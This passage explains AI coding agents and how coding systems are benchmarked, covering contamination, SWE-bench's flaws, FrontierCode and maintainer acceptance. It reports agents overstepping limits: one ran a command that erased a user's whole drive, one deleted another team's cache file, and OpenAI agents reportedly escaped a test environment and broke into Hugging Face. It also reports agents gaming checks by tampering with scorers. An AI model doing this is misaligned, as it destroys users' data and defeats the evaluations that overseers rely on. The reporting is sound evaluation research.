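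On 27 November 2025, a photographer and graphic designer in Greece, identified only as Tassos M, was using Antigravity to build a program that would sort photos by rating. He had turned on Turbo mode, which let the agent run commands without asking. While trying to clear the project's cache, the agent ran `rmdir /s /q d:\`, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* (2026). This Windows command deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation, and the agent ran it on the whole D: drive instead of the cache folder.

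The files bypassed the Recycle Bin and attempts to recover them largely failed, but Tassos had copies of most on another drive. He accepted part of the blame for trusting the tool, and put the rest on Google for not guarding against obviously dangerous commands. Google told The Register that it was investigating. This account comes from Tassos, who also published a video of the agent's console. The agent's widely quoted apology is poor evidence of the cause, because a model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

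Other users have reported losing parts of their projects. *CRITICAL BUG* (2026), a post on Google's forum, describes the loss of an entire C: drive on 21 July 2026, but the case is unconfirmed. There is no count of how many sessions end this way, so these reports show that the failure can happen but give little indication of how often.

A sandbox limits what a program's commands can access. One that allowed changes only inside the project folder would have prevented the loss of the D: drive. Google's first sandbox for terminal commands was off by default and worked only on macOS, according to documentation quoted by the blogger DeepakNess, so it could not have protected a Windows user. DeepakNess tried it but soon turned it off because it kept prompting him to run the same command to fix file permissions.

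Antigravity now has a "Full access" mode and a "Sandboxed" mode, which asks for review when the agent touches anything outside the user's trusted folders. Getting rid of the remaining interruptions is a fairly deliberate choice. According to a reply in the forum thread *Antigravity Turbo Mode Broken*, the user has to choose full access, let terminal commands always proceed, and separately allow all web addresses and all commands outside the sandbox.

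The default matters more, because many people never change it. In August 2026, a user in another thread, *Running commands causes agent stuck on "Working..." with Sandboxed mode*, said that a new installation of the Antigravity editor started in full access, and that the setting for terminal commands sometimes switched back to "Always Proceed". This is one person's report about the editor, and the desktop app may behave differently. If the report is right, new users get the least protection before they know what the agent can do.

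### Who reviews the work

Mohan's 2023 objection to the ten-file change was about review, and running several agents at once can make that problem worse. If each change takes half an hour to review, one developer can review at most 16 in an eight-hour day, however many the agents produce.

If most of those changes resembled Mohan's example, the developer would also have to repair them and would get through far fewer. Skimming would save time, but the developer could easily miss the inconsistent files.

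Better tests can take over some of the user's checking. Antigravity's agent runs the program and looks at the page in a browser, so the user gets a change that has already passed some checks. That helps with the eight inconsistent files if the inconsistency makes a test fail. It doesn't help when the code works but isn't what the developer wanted, which is likely when they have only a general idea of the goal.

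Some of Antigravity's users can't review code. The app has a layout for "knowledge work" that hides the terminal and the code changes, although Copes notes that it runs the same agent. These users can judge whether the result looks right, but they have little chance of spotting a dangerous command before it runs, so their protection has to come mostly from limits on what the agent can access.

Kevin Hou, who now works on Antigravity too, sees little future for developers who prefer to write code. He told Kleiner Perkins in April 2026 that "if you're typing, you will get left behind". In *How agents are reshaping software engineering*, Schneider (2026) interviewed Mohan for Google's blog on 30 November about how autonomous agents and the Gemini 4 models were changing everyday programming.

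In 2025, Mohan predicted that AI would write most code and that the number of engineering jobs would still grow. Both can happen if cheaper software leads companies to order much more of it, and if people still have to decide what to build and check the result. But if each developer produces twice as many changes, a company can instead make the same number with half the staff.

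## Measuring whether a coding system works

Each time Mohan's engineers changed their models or prompts, they had to find out whether the product had improved. In the 2023 Latent Space interview, he described how they did this for code completion, first with tests inside the company and then with measurements on real users.

Mohan discussed HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Each problem gives the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, such as reporting whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. The model writes the function, and unit tests run it on known inputs and check the results. Mohan thought this was a neat idea because it measures whether the code works, not just how well the model predicts the next token.

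OpenAI wrote the HumanEval problems by hand because its models had trained on much of GitHub, which might have contained answers to existing problems. But HumanEval is itself on GitHub, so the training data of a model trained on all of GitHub probably contains its answers too, a problem engineers call contamination. Swyx suggested that such a small file would hardly matter among so much training data. Mohan replied that the model would memorize it anyway. When people online reported that a single change had made their HumanEval score jump, he suspected that the benchmark had got into their training data.

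Codeium built its own tests, which covered more languages and more kinds of codebase. Mohan doubted it could have paid someone else to do this. He said the company could not release models without knowing how to evaluate them, and he wondered what would be left for a business to do if it outsourced its evaluation.

### What users accept

Codeium tested its system in-house, but the software did a lot of work before generating the prompt, and Mohan said only users could confirm that the result was good in all their languages. The company therefore released changes gradually, to 1% of users, then 10%, then 50%, and looked at how often people accepted the suggestions.

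He wanted hundreds of thousands of completions, if not millions, before trusting a difference. Some made-up numbers show why. Suppose users accept 30% of the old model's suggestions and 30.5% of the new one's. The typical error in the difference, from chance alone, is:

√(2 × 0.3 × 0.7 ÷ suggestions per model)

With 10,000 suggestions from each model, that is about 0.65 percentage points, which is more than the improvement. With 200,000 from each, it falls to about 0.15 points, clearly less than the improvement.

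The formula assumes that suggestions are independent. In practice, one programmer may see hundreds in a day and accept nearly all or nearly none of them, so the company needs even more suggestions than the formula gives. Codeium had about 10,000 users at the time, so the first stage of a release reached about 100 people, which is enough to catch a crash but not to detect a difference of half a percentage point.

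Mohan had learned to be careful as an intern at Quora, a question-and-answer site with millions of daily users. A change he made there looked good at first but much worse a week later, even though the site recorded hundreds of thousands of interactions an hour. He concluded that he had needed far more data. But with so many interactions, chance may not be the main explanation. People sometimes use a feature more because it's new, and weekend users may differ from weekday users. More clicks from the same afternoon wouldn't reveal either effect, so the test has to run longer.

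Users can also accept a suggestion and then change their minds. Swyx mentioned that GitHub Copilot checked some minutes later whether the code was still there. Mohan said Codeium did something similar but still considered initial acceptance the most important number.

By the 2024 Latent Space interview, he thought that what people did after accepting a suggestion was a better measure than the acceptance rate. If someone accepts ten lines and deletes four, the suggestion still counts as accepted, but the editor's record shows which six lines were kept. Ramachandran called this the "ground truth of what actually happened", and said that the company's extensions had already collected it before Windsurf. The record provides more information than the acceptance rate but doesn't fully measure quality, since a programmer may delete good code after a change of plan or keep a bug because nobody has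 noticed it.

### Commits with a part missing

Cascade was harder to evaluate than completion, because a single request could lead to many searches, edits and commands. Mohan's method used the history of open-source projects:

1. Find commits (saved sets of changes) that come with tests.
2. Remove part of a commit, so that the code is unfinished, as it would be in the middle of a developer's work.
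3. Withhold the commit message, which would describe the purpose of the change.
4. Let the system find the relevant code, work out what the developer was trying to do, and write the rest.
5. Run the tests.

Suppose a commit adds a currency to every invoice in a billing program. The engineers keep the new database column and form field, but remove the changes to the printed invoice and the monthly report. The system has to detect that the program now stores a currency but never prints it.

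Mohan withheld the message because he didn't expect developers to spell out everything they wanted. He compared the task to masked prediction, in which a model fills in something hidden from it.

Fanelli pointed out that this resembled SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark that also draws on GitHub's history. Each of its problems pairs a written issue from one of 12 Python projects with the change that resolved it, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The model gets the issue and the old code. The model's change must pass tests that failed before the fix, without breaking tests that already passed. In Mohan's test, the system has to infer the problem instead of reading a description of it.

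A final test either passes or fails, so engineers learn little from it about what to fix. Mohan therefore scored retrieval, planning and execution separately. He said this turned the problem into a continuous one, "a hill you can actually climb".

Retrieval is the easiest to illustrate. Take an invented commit that touches eight files, and suppose that six of them appear in the system's top 50 results:

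6 files found ÷ 8 files in the commit = 75%

If the engineers improve the search to find a seventh file, the score rises to 87.5%. The tests might still fail because the eighth file is missing, in which case a pass-or-fail score would not show the improvement. A test that checks only the top result could give a score of at most 12.5%, for one file, however good the rest of the list was.

Ramachandran described the top-50 measure in the interview. He said that most benchmarks for embedding search test whether a system can find one relevant item, whereas programmers need code from many places. To build an answer key, the company checked which files developers had edited together in old commits. Such files can be related even when a map of the links in the code doesn't connect them. One drawback is that the score doesn't account for the harm done by irrelevant results.

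Ramachandran called most coding benchmarks "kind of bogus", including HumanEval and SWE-bench, and said that no professional's work looks like SWE-bench. Mohan preferred having benchmarks to relying on "vibes", though he valued people's impressions because they can reveal where a benchmark is wrong. He said some teams had raised their SWE-bench scores by telling the agent exactly when to run pytest, a Python testing tool, and did worse without that instruction. He thought that chasing the last 10% of a benchmark probably worked against its purpose, and that it was better to find a new one.

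### Weaknesses of the method

Testing on public commits brings back the contamination problem that Mohan had warned about in 2023. Removing half a commit from the test doesn't remove it from the training data, and by 2024 his company was renting its planning models from laboratories that had trained them on data it didn't control. A model that had memorized the commit could reproduce the missing half and the withheld message without inferring either. Neither man mentioned this in the second interview. The company could avoid the problem by testing only on commits newer than the model, but it would have fewer commits to use and would need a new set for each new model.

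The tests may also reject good code, and withholding the message makes this more likely. In the billing example, a sensible system might add the currency to the customer's emails before the monthly report. Another developer might have wanted that, but it would fail the tests. Tests can also pass bad code. A test that only checks for the right currency symbol on the printed invoice will pass a program that shows yen with two decimal places.

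The answer key for retrieval includes some irrelevant files and omits some relevant ones. If a developer fixes a spelling mistake in an unrelated file in the same commit, the system loses marks for not finding that file. It also gets no credit for finding a file that the developer had to read but didn't change.

A commit records the finished change but not the steps that led to it, so the method as Mohan described it couldn't measure how well Cascade used a developer's recent actions. Using those actions was one of the main reasons for building an editor.

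A recent benchmark reduces the first of these problems. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes FrontierCS 2, for which researchers at Berkeley deleted the central piece of code from 48 published computer science projects. An agent gets five hours, without internet access, to write a better version than the original, so a model that just remembered the original code would only match it. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a better version in 28 cases.

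### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI had tried to repair SWE-bench in 2024. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. This became a standard test for new models, but in the six months to February 2026 the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models' limitations explained the remaining failures.

Its reviewers examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, about 82 problems. Often the tests were too narrow. One imported a function named `get_annotation`, but that name wasn't in the problem description, so correct solutions that called the function anything else failed. Other tests were too broad, such as one that checked three fixes when the description covered only one.

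Those 82 problems are 16.4% of the benchmark. If nobody could solve them fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, only slightly above the best model's existing score. Most of the remaining room for improvement therefore depended on passing faulty tests, which supports Mohan's view of the last 10%.

There was contamination too. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a parameter that was missing from the description, and the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI then tested its own, Anthropic's and Google's models for memorised answers. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID.

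OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-bench Pro, on which it found fewer and milder cases of contamination. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the older benchmark "Flawed". Ramachandran was right to distrust it, but he objected that its tasks were unrealistic. The problems OpenAI found could just as easily affect his own company's tests.

### Whether a maintainer would merge the change

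Code can pass every test and still be rejected by a project's maintainers. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by the testing organisation METR in which models with high benchmark scores often wrote changes that maintainers wouldn't accept. Lu and colleagues work at Cognition, which owns Windsurf, and their benchmark assesses whether the maintainer would merge the change.

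More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. They decided which criteria were "blockers", meaning they wouldn't merge a change that failed one. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of criteria it meets.

Some of the grading addresses the faults OpenAI had found. For some complex tasks, a language model adapts the tests to the names the agent has chosen, so a correct solution shouldn't fail for not using a particular name, such as `get_annotation`. Any tests the agent writes must fail on the original code, which shows that they detect the problem.

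In October 2026, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* introduced larger tasks and put more emphasis on requirements that the prompt leaves out. For example, the prompt may describe a bug in one place when the same bug exists elsewhere, and the agent should fix both. This is close to Mohan's concern with unstated intent, but the agent still starts from a written request.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score at launch, 45.5%, down from 54.6% on version 1.1. A change that clears every blocker can still lose marks for style, so the score doesn't measure the share of its changes that maintainers would merge.

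Cognition sells coding agents, so it has an interest in how people measure them. It doesn't seem to have designed the new version to favor its own model, SWE-2, whose score fell from 50.0% to 23.9%. The tasks are private, which protects them from contamination but makes them hard for outsiders to check. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page labels that version "Not enough info". Lu and colleagues also describe their main accuracy figure inconsistently. In one place, they say FrontierCode has an 81% lower rate of passing wrong solutions than SWE-bench Pro, and in another, they say it makes 81% fewer errors of both kinds than other leading benchmarks.

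### Agents that cheat

An agent may get a good score without doing the task, for instance by changing the tests or writing code that works only for the inputs they use. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it can reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose one model solves 50 of 100 problems honestly, while another solves 40 and passes 20 more by cheating. The second looks better, with 60 passes.

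The security company Gray Swan began publishing figures on this in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test with 25 scenarios and five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent assigned to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using.

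| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The Astra and Gemini 4 figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, and the others from a news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). There are only 25 scenarios, so small differences between models may not mean much, and the rates depend on how many chances to cheat each scenario offers. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to dismiss, and Google's models span most of that range.

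An agent can also cheat by looking up the answers during the test, a new kind of contamination that keeping the answers out of the training data does not prevent. According to InternetUA, in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

### From code to released software

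More code doesn't necessarily lead to more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads didn't rise to match the extra code either.

At the top of that range, activity goes from 100 to 280 while releases go from 100 to 130, so each release involves about 2.15 times as much coding activity. Some of the extra activity may be worthwhile, because a release can contain more features or better tests. Some of it is probably code that developers threw away, or changes still waiting for review. Codeium's measurements could not have separated these cases, because they did not track code after a developer kept it in the editor.
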